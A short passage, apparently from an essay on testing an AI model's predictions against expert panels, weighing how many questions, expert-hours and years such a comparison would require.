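The test needs many questions as well. If the model alone is right on 10% of them and the panel alone is right on 5%, the developer would need about 470 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 expert-hours each, the deliberations would take 14,100 hours, more than the whole deliberation budget. The developer could solve the memory problem by recording the model's and the panels' predictions about trials still under way, but the results might take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.
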